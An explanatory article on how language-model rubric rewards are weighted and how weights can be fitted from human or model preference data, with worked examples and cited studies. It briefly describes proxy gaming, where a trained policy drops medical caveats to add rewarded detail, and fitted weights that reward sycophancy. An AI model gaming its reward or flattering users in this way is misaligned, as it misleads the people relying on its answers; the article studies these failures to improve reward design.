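# Learning the weights of rubric criteria from preference data, and the risk of spurious preferences

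## Rubrics, criterion scores and weighted rewards

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to assess a language model's responses in tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice. A judge, sometimes a person but usually another language model, scores the response on each criterion, and those scores are combined into one total using a set of numbers called weights. Developers can use the total to rank responses or as the reward in training, in which case the model learns to write whatever gets a high total.

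One way to choose the weights is to infer them from people's preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the weights are then fitted so that the preferred responses tend to score higher. But people sometimes prefer a response for reasons nobody meant to reward. If raters enjoy flattery or mistake length for thoroughness, weights fitted to their choices will reflect that too.

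### Scoring one criterion at a time

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, so it has no parts to weight. Chen and colleagues treat it as a precursor more than a rubric proper. An analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, such as clarity from 1 to 5. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance.

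HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known atomic example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) grade HealthBench responses one criterion at a time. They give GPT-4 the conversation, the response and the criterion, and it returns a brief reason and a verdict of true or false.

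Write $s_k$ for the score on criterion $k$ (1 if the response meets it, 0 if it doesn't) and $w_k$ for that criterion's weight. The usual reward is the normalised weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

When the weights are positive, dividing by their sum keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, so prompts with seven and twenty criteria produce rewards on the same scale. The division also makes only the ratios of the weights matter, so doubling every weight leaves $R$ unchanged. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models with this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the most common way to combine the verdicts. The scores don't have to be binary, but binary scores make the arithmetic easy to follow.

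A rubric for an assistant that answers medical questions might have three criteria: the answer is accurate (weight 5), includes the caveats a patient needs (weight 3), and is detailed (weight 2). Here are four possible answers, with their totals under these weights and with the weights for caveats and detail swapped.

| Answer | Accuracy | Caveats | Detail | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 5, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
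| Accurate and detailed, no caveats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Accurate with caveats, little detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Accurate, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate, with caveats and detail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving one point of weight from caveats to detail reverses the order of the top two answers. Both are accurate, so the 5 cancels and their order depends only on whether caveats or detail has the larger weight. It is more worrying that, in the bottom two rows, a wrong answer with plenty of caveats and detail ties with a correct but bare one under either set of weights. This happens because in a sum any criterion can make up for any other. If the designers think nothing should make up for inaccuracy, a weight of 5 doesn't express that.

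### Negative weights

Some criteria describe faults, and many rubrics give these a negative weight. The formula then needs a small repair. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so that it equals the best attainable total, and a floor at zero catches responses whose faults outweigh their merits:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

A score of $s_k = 1$ now means that the fault is present. If we add a fourth criterion, "recommends a dangerous dose", to the medical rubric with weight −5, the reward for the accurate and detailed answer drops from 0.7 to 0.2 when the answer has this fault.

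When two criteria cover the same behaviour, their written weights are a poor guide to its influence on the score. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through a HealthBench conversation in which a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. The assistant, a product of their own company, mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which the floor raises to 0. If the same answer had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That instruction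 was therefore worth 20 points, although no single criterion carries more than 10.

The effect of a floor at zero also depends on where it is applied. Ravichandran and colleagues apply it to every response. Shi and colleagues let the score for a single conversation fall below zero and apply the limits only to the average over all conversations, so a disastrous answer lowers the average more than a score of zero would.

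Negative weights are optional. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrase each fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight. Since $-5s = 5(1-s) - 5$, rephrasing a criterion of weight $-5$ this way adds 5 points to every response. Both versions therefore rank responses to the same prompt identically, apart from the effect of the floor. But rephrasing changes the scale. In the medical example, the denominator grows from 10 to 15, so a dangerous dose lowers the score by a third of the full range instead of half.

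### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses and GPT-4o mini judged them against the rubric. An algorithm called GRPO then compared the rewards within that group of 16 and shifted the policy towards the better-scoring responses.

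Suppose the medical assistant writes both of the top answers in the table. Under weights of 5, 3 and 2 the update favours caveats over detail; under 5, 2 and 3 it favours detail over caveats. Repeat that over thousands of prompts and the two weightings produce noticeably different assistants. One common restraint appears in the objective that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give as typical:

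$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and the KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually its own starting point. A larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily, which limits how far training can optimize the policy for the weighted reward, whether or not the weights are right, but doesn't correct wrong weights.

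### Where the weights come from

HealthBench takes its weights from experts. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. This assumes that physicians can put a number on importance, and that a 7 from one physician means about the same as a 7 from another physician on a different conversation. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench doesn't transparently explain why one element ranks above another, so different items may follow different subjective standards. The objection comes from a competitor, but it seems fair to the extent that a number alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Expert weights are also expensive, and few projects can afford to hire 262 physicians.

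It is cheaper to have a language model write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write one for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers, and label every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. With only four labels, the weights are coarse. If the model labels both caveats and detail Important, the top two answers in the table tie.

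The generated rubrics also contain numerical weights, which can be poorly chosen. In a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, a response earns 3 points for showing the steps of the calculation and loses 1 for leaving out the risks of overcorrection. That weighting looks backwards for a medical assistant, although the rubric also covers the danger with a 4-point criterion for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

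This assumes that the model's importance labels reflect what matters, and Gunjal and colleagues' results give that little support. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with the labels scored 37.2% and one trained without them scored 38.8%, a difference they regard as minimal. They also tried replacing the explicit sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. This did somewhat better overall than the hand-set weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge trades off the criteria. They call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle and leave learned weights to future work.

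Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, get weights from correlations among the scores, with no human labels at all. If two criteria nearly always agree, counting both in full amounts to counting one thing twice. Their starting point is a bound on how often the weighted total picks the wrong response of a pair. The bound shrinks as this ratio grows:

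$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Here, $\mu_k$ is how strongly criterion $k$'s verdict points towards the truly better response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. Estimating $\mu$ requires preference labels, but Shen and colleagues argue that the correlations can be estimated from scores alone. They therefore set $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, which removes the correlations and then treats what remains as equally important.

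In the medical assistant example, if the three criteria vary equally, accuracy and detail have a correlation of 0.8, and caveats are independent of both, then accuracy and detail each get a weight of about 0.75 and caveats get 1. Caveats get the largest weight only because they are uncorrelated with the other criteria. The method assumes that a higher score on any criterion means a better response, and its weights are the best available only if each criterion carries the same amount of signal once the correlations are removed. Assuming equal signal may be tolerable when quality is spread over twenty small criteria, but it is plainly wrong when one of them is "the answer is accurate". Shen and colleagues make a similar point about weights from a language model, which they say work well only where one criterion clearly dominates and the model can tell which.

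They compared the weighting options on the same criteria, with GPT-4o as judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, equal weights picked the better response 70.0% of the time, weights from a language model 72.4% and correlation-based weights 73.3%. The difference between the last two is about three pairs out of 350, too small to mean much. On about 10,000 human preferences, the order was the same (71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%), and the larger sample makes the differences more reliable. Without any rubric, GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench and 67.1% on the human preferences, so having good criteria improved accuracy more than weighting them well did. These tests only measure how often a judge picks the better response from a fixed pair. A policy in training writes new responses, and a modest error in the weights can do more harm there.

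That leaves preference data, the source that most needs explaining. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Developers have long used such pairs to train neural reward models, networks that map a prompt and a response straight to a score $r$ with no separate criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, set out the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model:

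$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability, which is one half when the rewards are equal. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The result can be accurate, but the reasons for a given reward are spread across the network's parameters, and Xie and colleagues object to this opacity.

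A rubric with fitted weights uses the same kind of data but replaces the network with a short, readable sum. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, fits non-negative weights for a shared bank of criteria to pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. Anyone can then look up how much each criterion counts. This approach assumes that people chose for reasons the designers would endorse, and that the criteria capture those reasons. But the data can contain spurious preferences, which are patterns that predict the labels without being good reasons for them. For example, if raters choose long answers because they are long, and detailed answers tend to be long, the weight on detail goes up, and the weight alone doesn't show why.

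### Recovering the weights, and getting them wrong

Suppose the designers of the medical assistant would, on reflection, endorse weights of 5, 3 and 2, and we try to recover these weights from raters' choices. If a rater picks the answer with caveats over the detailed one, we can infer that caveats outweigh detail, but not by how much, since weights of 5, 4 and 1 predict the same choice. Other comparisons can narrow this down if the data contain them and the raters judge the answers on their merits. But a rater who prefers long answers may pick the detailed one instead, and enough such raters will change the fitted weights to 5, 2 and 3.

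A policy trained on those weights can drop caveats to add detail and get a higher reward for answers that its designers would consider worse, which is a simple case of proxy gaming. It is hard to say how far this goes in practice, because much of the evidence comes from hand-set weights and neural reward models, and a handful of fitted weights may not fail in the same way.

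## Fitting weights to comparisons between responses

It takes many choices to show how much more one criterion matters than another. People are not perfectly consistent, so how often they favor a criterion indicates how much it matters to them. Raters who choose the more accurate answer nine times in ten, but the more detailed answer only six times in ten, evidently care more about accuracy. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, turns such frequencies into weights.

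### From scores to differences

Take two responses to one prompt, A and B. The judge scores both on every criterion, which gives two lists of scores, $s^A$ and $s^B$. If the reward is a weighted sum, the gap between the two rewards depends only on the differences $d = s^A - s^B$:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_k w_k s^A_k - \sum_k w_k s^B_k = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

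$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

which is a logistic regression with the score differences as inputs. For pair $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the formula gives to A. The fitted weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable, so they maximise

$$\ell(w) = \sum_i \big[z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$$

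Every local maximum of this function is a global maximum, and any statistics package can find it. At the maximum, $\sum_i (z_i - p_i)\,d_{ik} = 0$ for every criterion $k$. For a yes-or-no criterion, this means that among the pairs where only one response meets the criterion, that response wins as often in the data as the fitted weights predict.

Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, the intercept, to the sum, but a model of comparisons should normally omit it. Two responses with identical scores should each have an even chance of being preferred, and swapping the labels A and B should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. An intercept violates both conditions because it amounts to a bonus for being labeled A. Many datasets also list the preferred response first in every pair, and an intercept could then explain all the choices without any contribution from the criteria.

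*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps the intercept for a good reason. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer used stored facts about the person, called memories, and the other didn't. The researchers always subtract the two answers' scores in the same direction, so the intercept captures any general liking or dislike for answers that use memories. One criterion is how relevant the memories are to the question, which the judge scores without seeing either answer. In an ordinary fit, this score would be the same for both answers and cancel out. It gets a weight here only because the two answers have fixed roles. For the same reason, the model predicts choices between these two kinds of answer but doesn't provide a reward for any single answer.

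### A worked example

Suppose raters of the medical assistant see 100 pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, and choose the accurate one 90 times. In these pairs $d$ is 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else, so the fitted weight for accuracy satisfies $\sigma(w) = 0.9$. This weight is the log-odds of winning, $\ln(90/10) = \ln 9 = 2.20$. In another 100 pairs the answers differ only in detail, and the detailed one wins 60 times, so the weight for detail is $\ln(60/40) = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$.

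Another 100 pairs would give slightly different counts. When all $n$ pairs differ only in one yes-or-no criterion, and the response that meets it wins a share $p$ of them, the standard error of the weight is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

This gives $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$ for accuracy and $1/\sqrt{24} = 0.20$ for detail. The 95% intervals run from 1.54 to 2.85 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 0.81 for detail. So the weight on detail is barely distinguishable from zero, and could easily be half or double the estimate. Narrowing its interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 1,600 pairs.

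The weights predict how often an accurate but sparse answer would beat a detailed but wrong one, even though nobody in this example has compared the two. The gap in reward is $\ln 9 - \ln 1.5 = \ln 6$, which means odds of 6 to 1, so the accurate answer should win 86% of the time. The combined uncertainties give this gap a standard error of 0.39, which puts the predicted share somewhere between 74% and 93%.

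That prediction assumes that the effects of the criteria simply add together, and it is easy to test. If raters saw 100 such pairs and chose the accurate answer only 70 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Raters would more likely be overlooking errors in detailed answers, which no fixed pair of weights can express.

The overall size of the weights also has a meaning here, unlike in the normalised rubric totals. Roughly, it describes how consistently raters choose, while the ratio of the weights describes what they care about. Halving both weights keeps the ratio at about 5.4 to 1, but the accurate answer then wins 75% of its pairs instead of 90%, and the detailed one wins 55% instead of 60%.

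These standard errors are probably too small because they treat every pair as independent. Raters usually judge many pairs each, and one person's choices resemble each other. If each rater judged ten pairs, and the model's errors on the same rater's choices had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for accuracy would rise from 0.33 to about 0.46.

### Rankings, and rules that allow no exceptions

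Some datasets contain rankings of several responses instead of pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, a response's chance is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For responses ranked from 1 down to $K$, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r_l}}$$

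With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Suppose instead there are three answers, one that is only accurate, one that is only detailed and one that is neither. Their exponentials are 9, 1.5 and 1. The accurate answer comes first with probability 9/11.5, or 78%. The detailed answer then comes second with probability 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so this ranking has a probability of 47%.

Splitting a ranking of four responses into its six pairs and running the ordinary fit would overstate the evidence, because the pairs aren't independent and the ranking took only three choices to make. The Plackett–Luce version, however, makes the strong assumption that the odds of choosing the accurate response over the detailed one are 6 to 1 whatever else is in the pool.

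Both models expect raters to be inconsistent, and they break down when nobody ever is. If the accurate answer wins 100 times out of 100, the log-odds are $\ln(100/0)$, which is infinite. This is a real problem when the labels come from a written rule, since a rule such as "any refusal ranks above a bomb recipe" has no exceptions. A hinge loss avoids it. Let $d_i$ now be the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one, and minimise

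$$L(w) = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_k w_k d_{ik}\Big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other, so the weights stop growing when every pair has that margin.

However, the hinge loss is a bad way to measure people's priorities, because the fitted weight depends on which side won the majority of comparisons but not on the size of that majority. For the accuracy pairs, the loss for weights between −1 and 1 is $90(1-w) + 10(1+w) = 100 - 80w$. It falls until the weight reaches 1 and rises afterwards. For the detail pairs it is $100 - 20w$, which is also lowest at 1. Both criteria therefore get a weight of exactly 1, although accuracy won 90 times and detail only 60.

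### Weights that the comparisons leave open

A criterion's weight can't be estimated if the two responses in each pair never differ on that criterion, however many comparisons there are. For example, if no response in the dataset recommends a dangerous dose, the difference on that criterion is always zero, so a weight of 0 and a weight of −50 give the same probabilities for every choice. This is a problem for safety criteria, because the failures that matter most are often too rare to appear in the comparisons.

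Preference data also can't separate the weights of two criteria that always move together. Suppose every accurate answer cites its sources and no inaccurate answer does. If raters choose the accurate, cited answer 90 times in 100, the fit determines only the sum of the two weights, 2.20. Weights of 2.20 and 0, 1.10 each, or 5 and −2.80 all fit the data equally well. They give different results once a policy writes an inaccurate answer with citations. With weights of 1.10 each, that answer scores the same as an accurate answer without citations.

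Real criteria are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. If the score differences on two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, each weight's standard error is roughly 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it is about 7 times. The sum of the two weights can still be estimated precisely, so a fitted model may predict choices very well even though its individual weights are close to arbitrary.

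Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the general problem with the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes and probably didn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but a plain Bradley–Terry fit has no basis for favoring the first explanation over the second. In their experiments, the raw representation of each option has 4,096 dimensions, so many different reasons could explain any choice. They therefore fit weights only on ten or fifteen meaningful dimensions proposed by a language model, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.

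A rubric does much the same thing by listing the permitted reasons in advance. This makes the fit manageable, but the list may be incomplete. For language model responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues' 15 dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between options. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but any part that people did care about ends up as noise or, as with length and detail, as extra weight on a correlated criterion.

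### Standardising and shrinking

Criteria often come in different units. Accuracy may be 0 or 1, detail may run from 1 to 10, and length may be a number of words. A raw weight is an effect per unit, so length can matter even when its weight is very small. If lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words, a weight of 0.002 per word is equivalent to 0.4 per standard deviation. Standardising the criteria before fitting, by subtracting each criterion's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts all the weights in units of effect per standard deviation. The means cancel when we subtract one response's scores from another's, so only the division affects the weights.

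On its own this just relabels the weights and leaves every prediction the same. It starts to matter when the fit includes a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call regularisation. The usual version, ridge or L2, maximises

$$\ell(w) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

Without standardising, this penalty would barely affect length, because the weight per word is tiny. Standardising fixes this but can make rare criteria look unimportant. If 1% of responses recommend a dangerous dose, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a raw weight of −5 becomes −0.5, which would look minor in a table of standardised weights.

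Here is what the ridge penalty does to the worked example, with the two criteria left as 0 or 1.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Accuracy weight | Detail weight | Predicted share for accuracy against detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 86% |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.29 | 72% |

The penalty shrinks both weights, but it shrinks the larger one proportionally more. The ratio between them falls from 5.4 to 4.3 at the strongest setting, so the penalty changes the relative importance of the criteria as well as the size of the weights. With more data, the same $\lambda$ would have less effect.

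A penalty also gives a single finite weight where the data don't determine one. If the accurate answer wins 100 times out of 100, the ridge fit with $\lambda = 1$ gives a weight of 3.36 instead of infinity. If it wins 1,000 out of 1,000, the weight is 5.2. Neither number measures how much raters care about accuracy. If accuracy and citations always vary together, ridge splits the combined weight of 2.20 evenly between them, because an even split minimizes the sum of squares. If no pair differs on dangerous doses, ridge sets that criterion's weight to zero. A common alternative, the lasso or L1 penalty, sums the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. It sets some weights to exactly zero, and when two criteria are near-duplicates, it often keeps one and drops the other.

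These defaults are sensible for predicting more choices of the same kind, but they are a poor guide for a reward, which should penalize dangerous doses even if the raters never saw one. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a second penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_k (w_k - \bar w_k)^2$, which pulls each weight towards a starting value $\bar w_k$ instead of towards zero. They take the starting values from people's own corrections to the preferences inferred from their choices, but designers could also start from hand-set weights. If this were the only penalty, a criterion that the comparisons never test would then keep the weight the designers gave it.

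### Choices made by people

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted weights to human choices from two public datasets, using 20,000 examples from each. HH-RLHF contains hired raters' choices between two replies from an AI assistant, while the preferences in SHP reflect Reddit users' votes on replies to a post. GPT-3.5 scored every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 criteria, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and readability. Go and colleagues added each reply's length, standardised the scores and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between paired replies. They chose the type and strength of penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest.

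They then repeated the procedure with a smaller judge, Flan-T5-XL. Here are some of the weights on HH-RLHF. A high score is meant to be good on every criterion except length.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 as judge | Flan-T5-XL as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
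| Takes account of context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The rank correlation between the two judges' sets of 14 weights is only 0.27, so Go and colleagues seem generous in describing the order as generally consistent, with a few exceptions. Detail and factual accuracy hold steady, but helpfulness falls from first place to ninth, and the weight on readability changes sign. The people and their choices were the same both times, so a change in their priorities can't explain the differences. Correlated criteria are a likely reason. Most of the 14 correlate positively with each other, and what one judge scores as helpfulness may overlap with what the other scores as attention to context.

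The predictions were much steadier than that. Go and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each half of the data and compared the resulting rewards. Once each half had more than about 500 examples, the rewards agreed closely, while those from two neural reward models trained on the same halves diverged. One would expect this from a model with 14 adjustable numbers. The agreement shows that the total reward is stable, but not that any one weight is correct.

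To test whether the rewards picked good responses, they used best-of-N selection, sampling 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Claude 2 then compared each selected response with a random one from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, it preferred the selected response 81% of the time when the rewards were based on GPT-3.5's judgments and 74% when they were based on Flan-T5-XL's, compared with 59% for a neural reward model built on Flan-T5-XL. On SHP the figures were 67%, 58% and 56%, so the advantage with the smaller judge was only two points. No humans checked Claude 2's preferences.

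It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score alone, with no other criteria, won 71% of the time on HH-RLHF, and the increase from 71% to 74% is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement over the neural reward model seems to come from using a general language model to score responses.

Go and colleagues also tested each method against a known reward. They used a large neural reward model instead of people to label the comparisons, fitted each method to those labels, and checked whether the fitted reward still tracked the original as N increased in best-of-N selection. On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation was 0.997 for the fitted weights with GPT-3.5 as judge, 0.926 with Flan-T5-XL, and 0.665 for the newly trained neural model. On SHP, the neural model fell to 0.057, while both sets of fitted weights stayed above 0.92. The GPT-3.5 runs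 had an easier test, because cost limited them to N = 16 while the others went up to 256.

Fitting the weights made a larger difference in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A language model read some of the labelled pairs and proposed the criteria, 12 in one run, and a ridge-penalised fit then set their weights. The researchers used only the 291 pairs where a participant strongly preferred one answer, because people who repeated the task three days later often reversed their slight preferences. On participants left out of the fit, the model predicted 72.8% of choices. A GPT-5.2 judge given the same kind of rubric but left to weigh the criteria itself predicted 59.6%. Always guessing the answer without memories would have scored 55%.

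When participants repeated their own strong choices, they picked the same answer 73.9% of the time (based on only 46 repeats), so 72.8% may be close to the ceiling. The largest weights were for more headings (0.65 per standard deviation), length (0.57) and relevance of the memories (0.39). The fact that headings predict choices doesn't mean an assistant's designers would want to give them that much weight.

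### Choices derived from written rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, removed raters from this step. At OpenAI, they had found that raters without precise instructions relied on their own judgment. In one experiment on self-harm, some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

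The researchers instead wrote down how the model should respond to each type of request, and broke this into simple statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The criterion scores are these probabilities, plus scores for broader classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". A class score multiplies the probabilities of several statements together, so it can express a requirement that they all hold, which a plain sum of separate criteria can't. The fit uses 18 to 23 scores, depending on whether the right response is a flat refusal, a gentle refusal or an answer.

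The comparisons are synthetic. For a request that the model should refuse, a language model might write one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one reply that contains the forbidden material. The written rules already determine the order of these four replies, so people don't need to compare them. The researchers did mark the statements true or false by hand for 518 replies, and used these labels to improve the judge's instructions. The judge needed to be a capable model, since average accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest model they tried and 44% for the smallest.

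The weighted sum doesn't work alone here. It is added to the score from a neural reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The weights therefore have to be large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score when the rules require it. If the helpfulness model gives a bomb recipe 4 and a refusal 1, a hinge loss with a margin of 1 would require the rules to favour the refusal by at least 4 points. The weights shouldn't be much larger than necessary, because the aim, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, is to enforce the safety rules while letting the ordinary reward model keep its influence over things like writing style.

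Mu and colleagues measured the result with an F1 score, which is high only if a model is both safe and useful. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The model trained on human safety labels refused too many harmless requests. The comparison tests the rules, judge and weights together, so it doesn't show how much fitting the weights contributed. By then, OpenAI had been using the method in its models since GPT-4, so it is one of the few fitted rubrics known to have shaped a widely used product.

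Weights fitted in this way reproduce a ranking that the developers had already chosen, rather than measuring anybody's taste. This works for refusals, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is harder for something like a good essay, where nobody can write out the ranking beforehand.

### Choices made by the model being trained

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more ambitious version. It starts from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned this into a rubric of 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the judge. About 60% of the criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

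Gaebler and colleagues put much of their work into making each criterion suitable for its own weight. A single scale for political balance, for instance, can't distinguish a response that argues both sides well from one that argues neither. They replaced it with one criterion for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones. They also separated feedback that is too harsh from feedback that is too soft, so that a higher score always means more of the same thing. Another language model then scored a fixed set of responses repeatedly, and AI agents rewrote the criteria it applied inconsistently.

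Some behaviour can't be detected from a single response. For example, praise for a poem may be sincere, or the model may have given it because the user said they loved the poem. For sycophancy and discrimination, the judge therefore compares the response with a new one to the same prompt without the user's opinion or demographic details, and scores how much the substance has changed.

Of the 329 criteria, 240 received no weight. The experiments covered political questions, harmful requests, feedback on people's writing, and job recommendations, where most of the criteria rarely applied. Gaebler and colleagues kept those whose scores in one of these settings varied at least as much as the scores of a yes-or-no criterion met 10% of the time. They also kept the criteria they needed for later experiments, which left 89. Dropping the rest is reasonable, since the data contained little information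 about them. But a criterion may have been dropped simply because the behaviour it describes was rare, even if that behaviour would be serious.

Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each produced the preference data for their own training. Each model read the full constitution and a pool of candidate responses, picked the best response, and then picked the best of the remainder until it had ranked them all. Gaebler and colleagues used maximum likelihood to fit the Plackett–Luce model, which describes this process of repeated selection.

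Each model had 800 rankings of two to nine responses. Treated as successive choices, these rankings give about 3,200 choices for 89 weights, or 36 per weight, compared with more than 1,400 examples per weight in Go and colleagues' fit. Half of the 3,200 choices come from political questions, which had the largest pools. Some weights are therefore likely to be imprecise, particularly where criteria overlap.

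The method is also circular, because the same model scores the criteria and ranks the responses. A quirk in its judgment can affect both sides of the regression and look like a real priority. Including the constitution in the prompt doesn't prevent this. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings reward sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. No person compared any of these responses, so the weights describe a model's interpretation of the constitution, which may differ from Anthropic's.

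As a rough check, Gaebler and colleagues compared the fitted rewards with five existing neural reward models. On harmful requests, the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with the neural models about as closely as those models agreed with one another. The GPT-OSS version agreed less closely, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other settings. Gaebler and colleagues don't treat close agreement as proof of quality, because neural reward models can reward sycophancy too.

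## What a criterion's weight measures

A criterion's weight only multiplies its score, so weights of 5, 3 and 2 for accuracy, caveats and detail don't by themselves show that accuracy matters most and detail least. A weight's effect also depends on what a higher score represents, how clearly the judge separates good answers from bad ones, and what the other criteria already cover, so two rubrics with identical weights can reward quite different answers.

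### Weights as exchange rates

Decision analysts faced this problem long before language models, in choices such as where to build an airport. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treat weights as scaling constants. A criterion's weight is the value of moving from the bottom of its scale to the top, relative to the same move on the other criteria. On this view, we can't say how important caveats are until we define the two ends of their scale.

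Suppose the caveats score runs from 0 for an answer with no caveats to 1 for an answer with every caveat a patient needs, and the full range is worth 3 points. After some training, every answer includes at least the main warnings, so the developers redefine 0 as "main warnings only". If the main warnings provided two thirds of the value, the new range is worth only 1 point, so the weight should fall from 3 to 1. If the developers leave it at 3, adding the last minor warnings raises the total score more than adding detail, which has a weight of 2.

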